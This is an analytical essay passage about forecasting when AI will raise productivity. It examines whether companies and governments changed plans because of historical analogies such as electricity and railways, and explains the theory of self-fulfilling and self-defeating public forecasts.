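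A chip factory needs machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, which must all start work years in advance. A supplier that is ready two years early has no customers, and one that is two years late delays everyone else. From 1992 the American industry published a joint roadmap that gave dates for each coming generation of chips, and companies from Asia and Europe joined later in the decade. Moore came to describe his law as more or less self-fulfilling, since any company that fell behind expected to lose to one that had kept up.

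The timing gives this account some support. In the late 1990s, a few years after the first roadmap, the gap between chip generations shrank from about three years to about two. Companies had begun to treat the published dates as a minimum target and tried to beat them. Their response made the roadmap less accurate, because chips arrived earlier than it had forecast.

There are good reasons to doubt that belief in Moore's prediction caused most of the progress. The doubling had gone on for 27 years before the first roadmap. Smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and, until the mid-2000s, used proportionally less power, so companies had reason to shrink them whether or not they knew of the prediction. Progress then slowed in the 2010s as the physics became harder, although the industry still had its roadmap and wanted to keep to it. The 1967 forecasts are further evidence, since offices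 were full of computers before the companies had agreed on any joint dates.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The industry may have put in this extra effort to keep the same pace because it was holding itself to a target, but it may equally have been responding to customers who would pay for better chips.

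The roadmap probably shifted each generation's arrival by a year at most and had little to do with why chips could keep shrinking. The years before 1992 are an imperfect comparison, because engineers already knew Moore's prediction and could plan around it privately. The coordination also depended on a few companies that shared suppliers and all gained by being ready at the same time. Millions of firms are now deciding how to reorganise their work around AI, and most have no supplier waiting on their schedule.

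## Who has studied the history, and what are they doing about it?

Many people who run AI companies or write AI policy cite electricity, railways and the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster needs to know whether this history affected what they did. The weakest evidence is a citation, which is easy to find in speeches and reports. Stronger evidence would show that someone changed a plan because of the history, but for that we need some sign that they would otherwise have done something else. The strongest evidence would show that the new plan changed an outcome. Only a changed outcome would move the date in the base forecast, and to establish one we need to know what would have happened without the new plan.

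### Microsoft

The best-documented reader of this history is Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. In the Jeffrey Ding episode of his podcast, *Tools and Weapons*, Smith told Ding that Microsoft had bought 600 copies of Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The first went to Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Smith had found the book by chance when his son, who works at RAND, was carrying a copy.

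Smith adopted Ding's thesis that countries gain most by spreading a general-purpose technology widely, and he emphasized training. In Microsoft's *The next great GPT* (2024), he retold Ding's cases. Apprenticeships and technical associations spread ironworking skills in Britain, land-grant colleges produced America's mechanical engineers, and university computer science departments did the same for software. He urged governments to adopt national strategies for AI skills, and expected AI to take decades to spread widely, as earlier technologies had.

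In January 2025, Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* called AI "the electricity of our age" and made training one of three national priorities. It also said that every general-purpose technology requires investment in infrastructure and skills, adding, "that's what we are doing". In *Winning the AI race*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Smith (2025) said the race required both innovation and diffusion.

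In July, Microsoft (2025) announced the largest programme, Elevate. The company promised schools, colleges and nonprofits more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years, and said it would help 20 million people earn a credential in AI skills within two years. In October, Microsoft (2025) promised AI training at all 34 community and technical colleges in Washington State. Ding had recommended to Smith that community colleges train AI engineers, but the Washington courses teach educators and other staff to use AI.

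No document shows that Microsoft was acting on Ding's book, although the sequence of events makes it look that way. The Elevate announcement does not mention Ding, and the new unit took over from Microsoft Philanthropies and another team that already worked with nonprofits. Smith also told Ding that training customers had been part of the company's strategy in the early 1990s, so the book recommended a practice that Microsoft had followed for thirty years and that helps it sell software. The $4 billion for Elevate does not suggest a change of direction either. It comes to about $800 million a year, or 1 percent of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year.

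Smith linked history to action more explicitly when he wrote about competition. In the 2024 essay, he recalled that the United States passed the Sherman Act, its main antitrust law, in 1890 in reaction to the industrial changes of the time. He expected governments to keep questioning how technology companies compete, and wrote that this perspective was "part of what led" Microsoft to adopt 11 AI Access Principles in February 2024, which are voluntary commitments about fairness and open access to its AI infrastructure and platforms. But Smith gave this explanation eight months later, and Microsoft had more immediate reasons. British regulators had begun asking about its partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, and the company had spent years fighting an antitrust case that the US government brought in 1998.

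Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) also draws a lesson from canals, railways, the electrical grid and highways: large construction programmes continue only if local people feel that the gains outweigh the drawbacks. Microsoft promised to ask utilities for rates high enough to cover the full cost of powering its data centres, and to replenish more water than it uses. Pledges like these cost money, so they are better evidence of a changed plan than a speech. But the company also cited rising electricity bills and growing local opposition, which would have been reason enough to make the pledges without the historical lesson.

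Microsoft now also measures how AI is spreading in more than 100 countries. Its *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) reports that over 1.2 billion people used AI tools in less than three years, a faster start than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. This is compatible with Smith's forecast of decades, because reorganising a company around a chatbot takes much longer than the few minutes needed to try one.

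### Governments

The White House promised in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." The comparison shows how much change officials expect from AI, but it draws no lesson from those periods about how to manage it. When the plan calls on the country to win, it invokes the space race, which rewarded whoever arrived first. Some of its measures would help AI spread, such as telling officials to ask businesses which federal regulations hinder its adoption. But an administration that favoured deregulation would probably have done that regardless of what it thought about the Industrial Revolution.

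Six months later, the president's Council of Economic Advisers drew on more history. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and examines whether AI could cause a second divergence. The council also compares the AI boom with railways, calculating that AI investment raised American output at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, while railway investment grew from 0.2 percent of national output in 1830 to 2.6 percent in 1854. These measures differ, as the council acknowledges, so the comparison is loose.

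The policies the paper credits with keeping America ahead were all in place before it was published. Congress passed the tax cuts for investment in July 2025, and the president ordered faster permits for data centres the same month and issued his order against state AI laws in December. Officials may have had the Industrial Revolution in mind when they made these decisions, but a paper published afterwards isn't evidence that they did.

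The history did influence which statistics the economists chose to watch. They note that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology bought in the 1970s and 1980s. They infer that AI's effects will appear late in productivity statistics, so they recommend tracking investment, adoption and the performance of AI models. This could affect policy, because officials who expect a lag are less likely to drop a programme when productivity fails to rise, and would take longer to notice if the programme had failed.

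China has set the most specific targets for adoption. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, issued a policy called AI Plus. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, across fields from farming to public administration. The policy is close to what Ding recommends. The State Council justifies it by citing China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and many possible uses for AI, but does not argue from the history of electricity or steam.

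Chinese leaders know such arguments. In a 2014 speech to the national scientific academies, Xi Jinping described a map of China that the Qing court had commissioned from Jesuit missionaries in 1708. The court locked the map away, so it did nothing for the economy, while the missionaries took their material home and published it. Xi concluded that science has to be put to use in society. No published document connects that speech to AI Plus, and Internet Plus, which the State Council launched in 2015, is a more obvious model for the policy. AI Plus also calls for breakthroughs in Chinese AI chips. Ding told Smith that this drive for self-reliance will slow adoption, since a country trying to spread a technology quickly should buy from whoever sells it.

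In 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak also said that AI would bring changes as far-reaching as the Industrial Revolution or electricity. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) lists him among the politicians interested in Ding's book. The book came out after he had left office, so it can't have shaped his government's policy.

### AI laboratories

Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, used the history of technology as a guide to AI's economic effects. All six authors held posts at Google or its parent company, and one was Google's chief scientist. They based a policy agenda for governments, employers and AI developers on the productivity lag and the need for complementary investment. They got some of the history wrong, crediting Moore's law to a "Robert Moore" and misstating the rate Moore gave in 1965. They did not identify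 any decision at Google that the history changed.

Anthropic's economists used history to decide what to study. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households, and personal computers 20 years to spread from early adopters to most homes. They argue that new technologies start out concentrated in a few places and a few tasks. They looked for the same concentration in the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found it. Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times its share.

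In its *Economic Blueprint* of January 2025, OpenAI used the history of car regulation to warn against burdensome rules for AI. The company argued that Britain lost its early position in cars because the Red Flag Act of 1865 made someone walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag. Parliament had written the law for heavy steam engines, two decades before the first petrol car, and exempted light vehicles in 1896. German and French firms were already selling cars by then, so the law may well have delayed Britain's car industry. But it is weaker evidence about rules that legislators design for the technology they are regulating.

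| Case | History cited | What followed | Highest grade the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, training | Ding's three industrial revolutions | Elevate, which extended older programmes | Citing |
| Microsoft, competition | Sherman Act of 1890 | AI Access Principles | Changed plan, on Smith's word |
| Microsoft, data centres | Canals, railways, grid, highways | Pledges on power and water | Citing; local opposition could explain the pledges |
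| US AI Action Plan | Industrial Revolution, space race | Deregulation, data centres, adoption measures | Citing |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Railways, the 1990s lag | Advice to track investment and adoption | Changed plan for measurement only |
| China's AI Plus | None in the case for the policy | Targets of 70 and 90 percent | None |
| Google | Steam, electricity, personal computers | Policy proposals | Citing |
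| Anthropic | Electricity, personal computers | Measures of AI use by country | Changed plan for measurement only |
| OpenAI | Red Flag Act of 1865 | Policy proposals | Citing |

No case in the table counts as a changed outcome. Most of the programmes are less than two years old, and the deadline for Elevate's 20 million credentials is July 2027. Even if Microsoft meets it, credentials are several steps away from higher output per hour, and nobody has set up a comparison with similar workers or regions that did not receive the training.

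### Different lessons from the same past

Microsoft has learned from the history of railways to keep its neighbours content, and the Council of Economic Advisers has used that history to show how large the AI boom is. In *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), written after OpenAI's finance chief raised the possibility of such support, Brookings points out that the American government carried much of the risk of building railways while their owners kept the profits, and that Congress later had to step in. Brookings concludes that essential AI infrastructure should be open to all users on equal terms.

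The disagreement over the Great Divergence is even sharper. The Council of Economic Advisers sees it as showing what a country can gain by leading, while Appel and colleagues see it as a warning that AI's benefits may go mainly to countries that are already rich, reversing the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up.

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle draws a third kind of lesson in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She points out that electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of Britain's national income and printing 0.5 percent. Both technologies transformed the economy and then became so cheap that their share of it shrank. If AI follows the same path, a company or country that plans to grow rich by selling AI itself may be disappointed, even if AI transforms the rest of the economy.

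Ding had complained about such choices before his book came out. Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) reports his view that China and the United States were both learning the wrong lessons from earlier industrial revolutions. Ding credits America's rise before 1914 to interchangeable parts and the machine tools behind them, though Smith's essay, in retelling his argument, gives electricity equal credit.

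Most of these lessons serve the interests of those who draw them. A software company concludes that countries should train people to use software, and an AI laboratory concludes that governments should regulate lightly. The lessons may still be true, but it is hard to tell whether the history persuaded anyone. Microsoft's power pledge and Anthropic's warning about inequality are less convenient for those companies, so they are somewhat better evidence that people there took the history seriously.

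### How officials choose their analogies

Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in foreign policy, where archives eventually open. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders learn most from events they lived through, especially early in their careers, and that greatly affected them or their country. They remember what happened better than why it happened, so they apply the lesson too widely. They are especially likely to repeat a successful policy in conditions that do not suit it.

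Ding's history probably gave Smith a better argument for something he had already learned from experience. Smith told Ding that the book resonated with Microsoft's leaders because "we saw it all play out" during the spread of computers. In his 2024 essay, Smith recalls the manuals he kept beside his first computer in 1985 and the training courses that employers bought.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard a course on the uses of history, collected cases of analogies that went wrong. In one case, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died in early 1976 of a flu resembling the strain blamed for the 1918 pandemic. With 1918 in mind, President Ford's administration set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had the injection, but the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some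 recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

Neustadt and May advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present case before using an analogy, and then to list how it resembles the past case and how it differs. AI resembles electricity mainly in that firms have to reorganise their work before they gain much. One difference is that AI runs on computers and networks that firms already own, while a factory in 1900 had to install motors and wiring. Another is that AI might do some of the reorganising itself, a possibility that Appel and colleagues mention in a footnote and credit to the economist Anton Korinek. Both differences suggest a shorter lag for AI, but few of the speeches and plans that compare AI to electricity mention either.

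One objection to this research is that leaders may decide first and look for an analogy afterwards. Yuen Foong Khong tested this idea in *Analogies at War* (1992), using declassified records and interviews about the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Officials invoked the Korean War in private as well as in public. The analogy also helps explain which option they chose. They inferred from Korea that American troops could save South Vietnam, but that pushing the North too hard would bring in China, as it had in 1950. President Johnson sent troops and increased the bombing gradually, rejecting the heavier attacks that some of his generals wanted. George Ball, a senior diplomat, had listed how South Vietnam differed from South Korea, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

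Khong showed that an analogy can change a plan, but doing so took a lot of evidence. He could compare the option officials chose with the ones they rejected, and read what they had told each other in private. For AI companies and today's governments, we have mostly speeches, blog posts and published plans. We know that Nadella received a copy of Ding's book, but not whether anyone at Microsoft cited it in a meeting to argue for one budget over another.

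Researchers could test whether history changes decisions about AI, but the closest attempt was not designed to do this. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day RAND workshop in June 2024 for 12 people, including business leaders, two former members of Congress and executive branch staff. The organisers gave every participant three case studies, on technologies that displaced workers, electricity and growth, and late nineteenth-century monopolies. The organisers thought the history had widened participants' imagination and made the discussion more realistic, but they had no comparison group. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops be designed to measure the benefit.

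### What earlier generations knew

Knowledge of the pattern only partly distinguishes today's actors from their predecessors. British railway investors in the 1840s had a closer precedent than AI investors have: the railway boom of the 1830s, which Andrew Odlyzko, a University of Minnesota mathematician who studies the history of technology booms, described in *This Time Is Different* (2010). That boom had been wildly speculative, and sceptics had predicted ruin, but shareholders who held on did well. When a much larger boom began in the mid-1840s, anyone who consulted recent history found a reason to buy.

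Investors in the 1840s also had access to published figures for railway traffic. Odlyzko argues in later work that these were enough to show that the new lines could not earn what investors expected. Many relied on the precedent instead and lost heavily.

Even an expert on manias could misjudge one. In 1841 the journalist Charles Mackay published *Extraordinary Popular Delusions*, still the best-known book on the subject, with a long chapter on the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Odlyzko found that in 1845, as editor of a Glasgow newspaper, Mackay told readers that the railway boom was sound and that comparisons with the South Sea Bubble were mistaken. His new edition in 1852 gave the railway mania little more than a footnote.

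Managers who bought computers in the 1990s also had a precedent to study, in David's 1990 article on the dynamo. Few managers read economics journals, but they could find the same lesson that year in the *Harvard Business Review*. There, Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor, told companies to stop using computers to speed up old procedures and to redesign the work instead, much as factories had taken down their overhead shafts. His advice became a management craze called re-engineering, but knowing what to do did not make it easy. In a 1993 book, he and James Champy estimated that 50 to 70 percent of companies that tried it did not get the dramatic results they wanted.

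Today's actors have some advantages over these predecessors. They can study the whole of the computer lag, which David's readers were still living through, and have current data on how quickly AI is spreading. Personal experience may matter more, if Jervis is right about how leaders learn. In 1990 almost no working manager had seen a factory change from steam to electricity, but many of today's senior executives began their careers as offices were adopting personal computers. That experience may help them recognise the need for retraining and new procedures sooner, but it may also lead them to expect AI to resemble the personal computer more than it does.

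The computer lag of about 43 years already includes whatever benefit managers got from knowing about electricity, although they could use that knowledge only in the last few years of the lag. The base forecast should therefore shorten AI's lag only to account for knowledge that the computer buyers of the 1990s lacked, or for things people can now do earlier than those buyers could.

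## Can a forecast be right if people react to it?

Allowing for what people have learned creates a logical problem, because people can also react to the forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces that AI will take 30 years to raise productivity, and managers who dislike the prospect reorganise their firms early, so that it takes less than 30. If the forecaster anticipates this and announces 15 years instead, managers see less need to hurry, and it takes more than 15. It isn't obvious that any number would be right once managers had reacted to it.

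### From Morgenstern to the wheat growers

Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to a public forecast, the forecaster would correct for the reaction, people would react to the correction, and so on without end. He illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train and can get off at the terminus or at a station on the way. Moriarty will go wherever he expects Holmes to get off, and Holmes will avoid wherever he expects Moriarty to go, so neither can settle on a prediction of the other.

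The American sociologist Robert Merton gave a historical example in 1936. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers who heard it formed unions, and the unions' bargaining slowed the decline that Marx expected. Merton later called such predictions suicidal, though the usual word now is "self-defeating". He is better known for naming the opposite, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. This is a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. For example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

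Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened. In a bank run, for example, the depositors think the bank was insolvent all along and don't see that they brought it down. By this narrower definition, Moore's law was not a self-fulfilling prophecy after 1992, because chip companies knew they were working to a shared timetable. They were more like British drivers, who keep left because they know everyone else will.

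The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it. In the myth, a king hears that his son will kill him and abandons the child, who therefore doesn't recognise his father when they meet and kills him in a quarrel. In Popper's modern example, experts predict that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Everyone sells on the third day, so prices fall too early for the prediction to be right. He described the effect in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), an attack on the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course.

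In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck retold an example that was already standard. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and use much of their land for something else, so the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

### Reacting to the history instead of the forecast

Buck's economist could have protected the forecast by keeping it secret, but only if the growers had no other way of reaching the same conclusion. Suppose they have noticed that high prices one year usually bring a glut the next, because everyone plants more. After a year of high prices they may plant less, and the economist's forecast of a glut will then fail even if nobody else has seen it. Harel (2026) makes the general point in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that people who believe a theory can sometimes work out its predictions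 for themselves.

Most of the reaction that matters for AI is probably of this kind. Executives and officials who cite electricity have read David or Ding, or a summary of them, and can see that the productivity lag may last decades. Not publishing the 2055 date would therefore change nothing for them.

Forecasting is easier in one respect if people react only to the history, because the outcome is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. The forecaster then avoids Morgenstern's endless corrections. Suppose knowledge of electricity's 37-year lag would lead firms to cut AI's lag to 25 years. A forecast of 25 years would be right whether or not it was published. But that number is hard to find. The forecaster can't get it from the old lags, because the factory owners who produced them had no such history to react to.

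Harel proposes a test for whether a theory has defeated itself. Its predictions must have been true before the relevant people believed it and become false afterwards because of their reaction. Earlier philosophers had compared what happened with what would have happened if the prediction had stayed secret, which nobody can observe. Harel's before-and-after comparison uses only observable results, but to show that the reaction made a prediction false, someone still has to judge what would have happened without it. For general-purpose technologies, the "before" period also contains only two or three cases, and a war and a new immigration law affected the best-known one.

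### The 1954 theorem

In 1954 two papers showed that Morgenstern had given up too soon. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon applied the same mathematics to elections. Both papers assume the forecaster knows how people would respond to any forecast.

If the published forecast is *f*, the outcome that follows is *R*(*f*), where *R* stands for the whole chain of reactions. The theorem requires forecasts and outcomes to lie in a range from a lowest value *k* to a highest value *K*. It also requires *R* to be continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

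If the forecaster publishes the lowest possible value, *k*, the outcome can't be lower, so *R*(*k*) is at least *k*. If the forecaster publishes the highest possible value, *K*, the outcome can't be higher, so *R*(*K*) is at most *K*. As the forecast rises from *k* to *K*, the outcome therefore starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. Because the outcome can't jump, the two must be equal at some value *x*, where *R*(*x*) = *x*. This *x* is a consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call it a fixed point. A theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends the argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

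An invented example shows how this works for a productivity lag. Suppose the longer the lag people are told to expect, the harder they work to shorten it, so that

*R*(*f*) = 30 − 0.5*f*

A published forecast of 30 years produces a lag of 15, and a forecast of 15 produces a lag of 22.5. A forecast of 20 is still correct after it is published, because people's reaction to it shortens the lag from 30 years to 20.

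Simon was interested in polls. Suppose a candidate would win 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. With a bandwagon effect, some voters join the likely winner, and each published point above 50 might add half a point to the result. If a pollster publishes 55, the candidate wins 57.5 percent, but if the pollster publishes 60, the candidate wins 60 and the forecast is right. With an underdog effect, some voters sympathize with the likely loser. If each published point above 50 takes a quarter of a point off the leader's result, the forecast that matches the result is 54.

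In these papers, a forecast is accurate if the published number equals the outcome. That number may differ from the private forecast, the number that would have been right if nobody had heard it. More than one forecast may also be accurate in this sense. If depositors believe whatever a trusted analyst tells them about a bank, the analyst can correctly forecast either that it will survive or that it will collapse, and the choice of forecast determines which happens.

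Buck accepted the theorem but misread it. He thought a correct public forecast was possible if the forecaster's successive corrections converged on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this a tempting mistake in *Reflexive Prediction*. Their proof involves no sequence of failed forecasts. The consistent forecast exists from the beginning, whether or not a forecaster who corrects one error at a time would ever reach it.

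### When no single number is right

The proof fails if the outcome can jump. Suppose people act only when the forecast seems alarming. If they hear 25 years or more, they reorganise at once and the lag is 15 years. If they hear anything less, they relax and the lag is 30 years. No forecast can then be right, because any forecast of 25 or more is too high and any forecast below 25 is too low.

Harel argues that jumps are common. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can be 40 or 50 percent but never 45. Newspapers round the forecasts they print, and shoppers who would pay $39.99 may refuse to pay $40. These examples break the theorem's conditions, but most do little harm in practice. If the outcome jumps past the forecast, some forecast close to the jump misses by no more than about half the size of the jump. With a jump of a few percentage points, a forecast can still be nearly right.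 The jump of 15 years in the example is a serious problem, because even the best single number, just under 25, misses by slightly more than five years.

Whether AI's lag could jump like this depends on how many people make the decisions. A single firm may well have a threshold, but a million firms won't all have the same one. Suppose their thresholds are spread evenly between 20 and 30 years, and the lag falls in proportion to the share of firms that act. A forecast of 24 years then leads 40 percent of firms to act, which cuts the lag from 30 years to 24, so a consistent forecast exists again. A large jump is more likely when a few governments or laboratories decide, for example if one alarming report would persuade a country to pay for retraining its whole workforce.

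A forecaster can also publish a range. In the example with the jump, "15 to 30 years" is correct however people respond, because the lag is always either 15 or 30 years. But the range is much less useful to anyone deciding when to invest.

Correct public forecasts are harder to make under uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster wants to announce the right probabilities for prices in many markets, using data that traders also care about. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. The 1954 theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that richer forecasts can remain correct once published.

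### Reactions nobody can predict

Harel divides self-defeating reactions into three types. In the weak type, the forecaster can predict the reaction, and people pursue their own goals without caring whether the forecast is right. The wheat growers and all the invented firms above are examples. A correct forecast may or may not exist, depending on whether the outcome jumps.

In the strong type, nobody can predict the reaction because it is creative. Harel imagines a physicist who forecasts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, correctly judging that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer who hears the forecast invents one that can. The physicist could not have included the invention in the forecast without already having the idea. Popper had similarly argued that we can't predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and we can't know in advance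 what we will discover.

Creative reactions could matter a great deal for AI. Someone who has read that electricity's gains were delayed by decades of reorganisation might build an AI system that does the reorganising. Harel says correct prediction is always impossible in such cases, but this follows from defining them as unpredictable. A forecaster who can't foresee a particular invention may still know how often people facing a similar obstacle have found a way around it, and can widen the forecast's range to allow for that.

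In the vicious type, people set out to make the forecast false. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show a coin first, and thought it unimportant in practice, but Harel disagrees. Suppose a ministry sets the price of wheat and forecasts that growers will supply enough at that price. Growers who want a higher price could produce less, accept a loss for a season and then point to the shortage as proof that the ministry was wrong. Harel suggests this may explain some of the shortages that follow price controls, but admits it is hard to verify because firms would hide what they were doing.

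A vicious reaction requires control over the outcome. An AI laboratory could try to embarrass sceptics by beating their forecast of a test score. Nobody controls output per hour across a whole economy, so this type of reaction is unlikely to affect the forecast of 2055.

### Can anyone find the consistent forecast?

Even if a consistent forecast exists, a forecaster may have no way of finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know *R*, which depends on how many people will believe the forecast. In the first example, suppose only half as many people believe the forecast as expected, so the reaction is half as strong and *R*(*f*) = 30 − 0.25*f*. The consistent forecast is now 24. If the forecaster expects everyone to believe the forecast and publishes 20, the actual lag is 25 years.

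Grunberg and Modigliani answered the objection by arguing that anyone who can make a correct private forecast must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and so must also be able to work out the reaction to a public forecast. They concluded that private forecasting was the real difficulty. Their answer works for a forecaster with a full model of the economy, but a reference-class forecast comes from a list of past outcomes. It can be right for years without containing any information about how people would behave if they knew the list, so the objection still applies to forecasters who use this method.

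A rough estimate of *R* is still useful. Suppose the forecaster knows only that each forecast year removes between a quarter and three-quarters of a year from the lag. Publishing 20 then produces a lag of 15 to 25 years, an error of at most five. Publishing the unadjusted 30, which assumes no reaction, produces a lag of 7.5 to 22.5 years, an error of 7.5 to 22.5.

The forecaster might also learn *R* by trial and error. Machine-learning researchers have studied this approach because companies use their models to make decisions about people. A bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens if the bank repeatedly retrains its model on the results of using the previous version. They call a model stable if no alternative would have made smaller errors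 on the outcomes that the model brought about. They proved that, under some technical conditions, retraining leads to a stable model if people's reaction is mild enough.

When the forecast is a single number and errors are squared so that large ones count more, "mild enough" means that changing the forecast by one year changes the outcome by less than a year. In the first example, it changes the outcome by half a year. A forecaster who starts at 30 and always publishes the last result as the next forecast gets 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. In the example with thresholds spread between 20 and 30 years, changing the forecast by one year changes the outcome by a year and a half. Starting from 25, the results are 22.5, 26.25 and 20.6, each further from the consistent forecast of 24. A consistent forecast still exists, as Grunberg and Modigliani had insisted to Buck, but repeatedly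 publishing the last result will not find it. With a single shared threshold, the results alternate between 15 and 30 forever.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found a method that works even when the outcome jumps and the forecaster doesn't know *R*. The forecaster publishes a series of forecasts, adjusting each one based on earlier errors, and then picks at random from the forecasting rules used so far. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of outcomes observed, so halving it takes about four times as many outcomes.

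In the example with the jump at 25 years, the forecaster could publish 25 one time in three and 24.9 two times in three. The first forecast produces a lag of 15 years and the second a lag of 30, so the lags average 25 and the forecasts just under 25. Perdomo's method can also keep forecasts right on average within groups that the forecaster specifies in advance, such as older and younger borrowers. But each forecast in this example is wrong, by ten years or by about five.

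Palacio-Vera's own model offers another solution, in which the public does the learning. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a group contains enough hermits and people revise their expectations after each error, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If almost everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on the forecaster's credibility. Firms adopting AI could be hermits, waiting for rivals to make the expensive mistakes, or trackers, buying because their rivals are buying.

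| Work | What "accurate" means | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Grunberg and Modigliani; Simon | The published number equals the outcome | A limited range, no jumps, and a known reaction |
| Jordan | The announced statistics are correct for the economy that results | A very narrow class of data; otherwise it may be impossible |
| Perdomo and colleagues | No other model would have made smaller errors on the outcomes this one produced | A mild reaction and repeated retraining |
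| Perdomo | Errors average out to about zero, overall and in groups chosen in advance | Many observed outcomes and some random choice |
| Harel | The prediction is true | A predictable reaction, and nobody trying to defeat it |

Most of these ways of learning need repetition. A bank makes thousands of loans, but AI's first visible effect on productivity will come only once, so a forecaster can't publish a forecast of 2055, watch what happens and start again. Random choice doesn't help either, because there is only one outcome and so nothing to average. Trial and error could still improve forecasts of things measured every year, such as the share of firms using AI, and those forecasts might show how strongly people react to them.

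An accurate forecast may also be a poor one to publish. In the example with the jump, a forecaster who is paid for accuracy and has to publish one number would choose 24.9, which would lead people to relax and make the lag 30 years. Publishing 25 would roughly double the error but bring the benefits 15 years sooner. Perdomo gives a related example, in which an event's probability always ends up one percentage point closer to even than the forecast. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and very slightly more is right on average but gives no clue to what will happen. Announcing zero would make the event rare, so the forecast would be nearly right 99 times out of 100.

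### What a correct forecast proves

A forecast can come true without supporting the theory behind it, though people usually take its success as evidence. Kopec (2011) shows why in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*. An economist with worthless theories predicts that a healthy bank will collapse. Customers hear the prediction and withdraw their savings, which makes the bank collapse. The announcement would have ruined the bank whether the theories were good or bad, so the collapse is no evidence for them.

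Usually an announcement only makes an event more or less likely. Kopec measures the event's value as evidence in such cases with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. The event supports the theory if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

He imagines three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, so the analyst predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is true and 1/4 when it is false. A win for X is three times as likely if the theory is true, so it is fairly good evidence for the theory.

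Now suppose the analyst announces the prediction, and B responds by voting for X. X is certain to win if the theory is true and has an even chance if it is false, so the ratio falls to 2. In another version, A responds by voting first and telling the others. If A chooses Y, B and C both vote for X, but if A chooses X, they toss their coins as before. X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and with certainty if it is false. The ratio is then 3/4, so the successful prediction is evidence against the theory. If B and C instead vote for X when A does, and toss their coins when A chooses Y, the ratio rises to 4.

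To judge whether people's reactions make a correct forecast stronger or weaker evidence for a theory, we need to know how they reacted and whether they would have done the same if the theory were false. If productivity surges around 2055, the theory of general-purpose technologies may have been right, or firms may have planned their investment around a date they had read about. If the surge comes in 2035, supporters of the theory can say that people learned from history and moved faster. Unless they said beforehand how large a reaction they expected, no date would count as evidence against the theory.

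### When a historical pattern stops holding

Three ideas from economics and finance apply more directly to people who extrapolate from history, because they don't depend on anyone publishing a forecast.

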